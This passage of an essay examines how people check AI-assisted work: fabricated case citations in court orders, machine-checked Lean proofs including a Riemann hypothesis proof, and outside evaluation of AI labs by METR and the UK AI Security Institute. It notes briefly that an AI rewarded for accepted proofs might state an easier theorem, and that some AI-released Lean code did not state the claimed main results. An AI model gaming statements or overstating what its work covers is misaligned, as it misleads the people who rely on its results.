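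In a later Georgia case, Hannah Payne, who was serving life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial. The trial judge refused in an order that the prosecutor had largely drafted, using AI. According to FindLaw's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, nine of the order's citations either did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for. In May 2026, the state's Supreme Court threw out the order, barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, and told the trial court to write the new order without help from either side's lawyers. Payne had to wait for another decision, though she had done nothing wrong in these filings.

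Judges' own staff have made the same mistake. In July 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi, Henry Wingate, blocked a state law on diversity programmes in an order that named people who were not parties and quoted phrases that were not in the law. Wingate later said that a clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on a draft that the court published by mistake. The state's lawyers reported errors within two days, but the corrected order still cited a nonexistent case, as Robinson (2026) recounts in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out the injunction Wingate later issued and gave the case to another judge, but imposed no sanction.

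A ruling can also spread an error, because other lawyers cite it. Another federal judge, Julien Neals, withdrew an opinion that contained invented quotations. Plaintiffs in a related case had already cited it to support their own claim, according to *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* in Today's General Counsel. Confirming that the opinion existed would not have revealed the invented quotations, because the decision itself was real.

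### Errors that a lookup misses

Anyone can look up a citation for free on CourtListener, a website that Hicks's employer, the Free Law Project, runs. This exposes citations to cases that don't exist, but someone has to read a real case to see whether it supports the argument. Finding out whether a later court overturned it usually takes a paid database. Only a lawyer who knows the client's situation is likely to notice that a brief has conceded a point it should have fought. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest AI models sometimes conceded such points.

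If AI tools stop inventing cases, they will still misuse real ones, and courts will lose a useful warning sign. A judge who finds a fake case knows immediately that nobody checked the document and that the rest of it deserves distrust, but a brief that misuses ten real cases looks like ordinary legal writing.

AI can do some of the checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in extracts from old briefs and asked AI systems to find them. With search tools, GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was 55%. This implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. Errors are presumably rarer in ordinary filings, so a larger share of the warnings there would be false alarms. A clerk could still save time by reading only the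 flagged citations, but would miss about one error in six.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians traditionally accept a proof after other experts have read it. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, lets a computer check the proof instead. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains that Lean is designed for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs, and that its library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of checked mathematics.

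Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first define an even number as twice some whole number. The two numbers are then 2*j* and 2*k*, and their sum is 2(*j* + *k*), which is also twice a whole number. In Lean, they write the definition, the claim and each step as code. A fairly small program called the kernel then checks whether every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on whether a professor or a chatbot wrote the proof, or on whether anyone finds it convincing.

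On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without stopping. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

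They had asked four questions:

- Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis?
- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
- Does the code prove that statement and not a slightly different one?
- Do the proof checkers accept every step?

Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the one in Mathlib, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026) published running times for such checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. One independent checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

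Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool made by the company whose AI had found the proof. This matters little here because anyone can run the same programs without Claude and compare the results, though it would be a serious weakness when checking a legal brief.

Using several checkers protects against faults in Lean itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, points out that Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through. A false proof would now have to get past programs that different people wrote in different languages. These programs are much less likely to make the same mistake than two chatbots, which often share errors.

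### What mathematicians still have to judge

The kernel doesn't check whether the statement means what its author intended. If a theorem begins "for every number that is greater than 5 and less than 3", it is true whatever comes next, because no such number exists, and Lean will accept it. A contradiction like this can be hard to spot in a long list of technical conditions. An AI rewarded for producing accepted proofs might also choose a statement that is easier to prove than the one people wanted.

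Experts had written and vetted the Mathlib statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit the proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) notes. People had to understand only that short statement and could leave the proof's 17 million lines to the checkers. Most new theorems have no existing statement in Mathlib, so somebody has to check that the code matches the claim.

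OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 shows why this comparison matters. About 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts without code because of a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean catches. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper presented a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary from the paper.

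OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did. The corollary was still an impressive result. The paper's proof of the conjecture may also be correct, but the code doesn't settle whether it is. In November, Xena noted that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on much of OpenAI's release.

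Mathematicians also read proofs to learn why something is true and to find methods that might work elsewhere. Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, KIberblick wrote that nobody had yet understood it. Mathematicians can safely use the result without understanding the proof.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who include some of Lean's leading experts, support translating mathematics into Lean on a large scale. But they worry about haste and warn that doing it badly will probably cause "lasting damage". Other mathematicians will build on the definitions in a shared library, so a poor choice can be hard to reverse.

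Machine checking could leave experts more time for definitions and ideas, since they would no longer need to search hundreds of pages for a wrong sign. That would support Clark's view. But recognising a bad definition probably takes experience working with the objects it describes. If future mathematicians leave most proofs to AI, they may have less of it, and Bainbridge's problem would reappear in the one part of the job that the checkers can't do.

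### Evaluators who need the company's permission

A proof assistant's kernel can't check whether an AI system is safe to release, because nobody has a formal definition of "safe" to check it against. Outside evaluators have to run tests and interpret the results, and for an unreleased system they first need the developer to give them access.

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Using internal company data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which ordinary readers of the report had no way to discover.

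However, the published version leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed this evidence because it could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, but a company could give the same reason to hide something embarrassing, and readers can't tell which reason is the real one. METR saw the evidence, so readers need to trust only METR, not Anthropic, about the conclusion. With the Riemann proof, by contrast, anyone who doubted the certificate could download the files and run the checks again.

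The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has more resources than most outside evaluators. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Its access to models can be much deeper than a customer's. In December 2026 it reported on two OpenAI models that it had tested, with the models' safeguards switched off, against a simulated company network. But it has relied on companies to provide access voluntarily, so a company unhappy with its findings could in principle offer less next time.

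The institute disclosed in the same report that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. This suggests the institute is honest, but hardly anyone outside it could have found the error otherwise. Evaluators face no equivalent of an opposing lawyer, who has the same documents and a strong reason to look for mistakes. Rival AI companies have that reason but lack the access. Having two evaluators work separately on the same system would come closer to providing this check, though it would double the cost and require the company to give both access.

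### Choosing between experts

Most people will never read an AI evaluation, let alone repeat one, so they have to decide whose account of it to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who lacks the knowledge to judge experts' claims directly can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree.

Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence that a novice might use. The first is how the experts argue. A novice may not understand the experts' evidence but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman recognised that judging experts this way can favour skilled debaters over knowledgeable ones. AI can make the problem worse, since the methods that made Hackenburg's models more persuasive often made them less accurate.

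A novice can also count how many other experts agree, but Goldman objected that followers who believe whatever their guru says add no support to the guru's opinion. Similarly, twenty articles about how fast AI is improving may all rest on one METR estimate, in which case their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is right.

Goldman's third kind of evidence is experts' credentials and the judgement of other experts. These work better in medicine, where licensing is long established, than in AI evaluation, where most of the people qualified to judge the work have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access. The fourth kind is the experts' interests. An AI company gains if customers think its product is safe. It may also gain if investors think its product is extremely powerful, so a frightening claim isn't necessarily against its interest. Critics can have interests too, such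 as selling books or funding campaigns. These interests are a reason to examine a claim more closely, but they don't make it false.

Track records are the most promising of the five, because a novice can sometimes check them without expertise. In Goldman's example, few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. Courts and mathematicians have made some of their claims checkable in a similar way. A defendant with no legal training can look up a prosecutor's citation, and someone who knows no number theory can see that several independent checkers accepted a proof.

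Claims about AI are often too vague to score. "Our model will transform medicine" gives no date for checking whether it came true, whereas people could score a forecast that a model will pass a named test by a named month. Claims about rare disasters are harder to score, because years without a disaster could mean either that an expert was right that the risk is small or that the expert was wrong but lucky.

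Surveys suggest that the public starts from general distrust. In a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 American adults, taken in 2024 and published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. Most of the AI experts Pew also surveyed shared both doubts.

This distrust may protect people from some false assurances. But Pew asked whether companies and the government would behave well, not whom people would believe about what an AI system can do. Someone can think a company is irresponsible and still accept its test results or rely on its chatbot for advice every day. Distrusting everyone equally also doesn't help a person choose whom to believe when METR and Anthropic disagree about how fast AI is advancing. To choose, they would need to know that METR had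 seen Anthropic's internal data and that most of the strongest evidence was missing from the version they could read.
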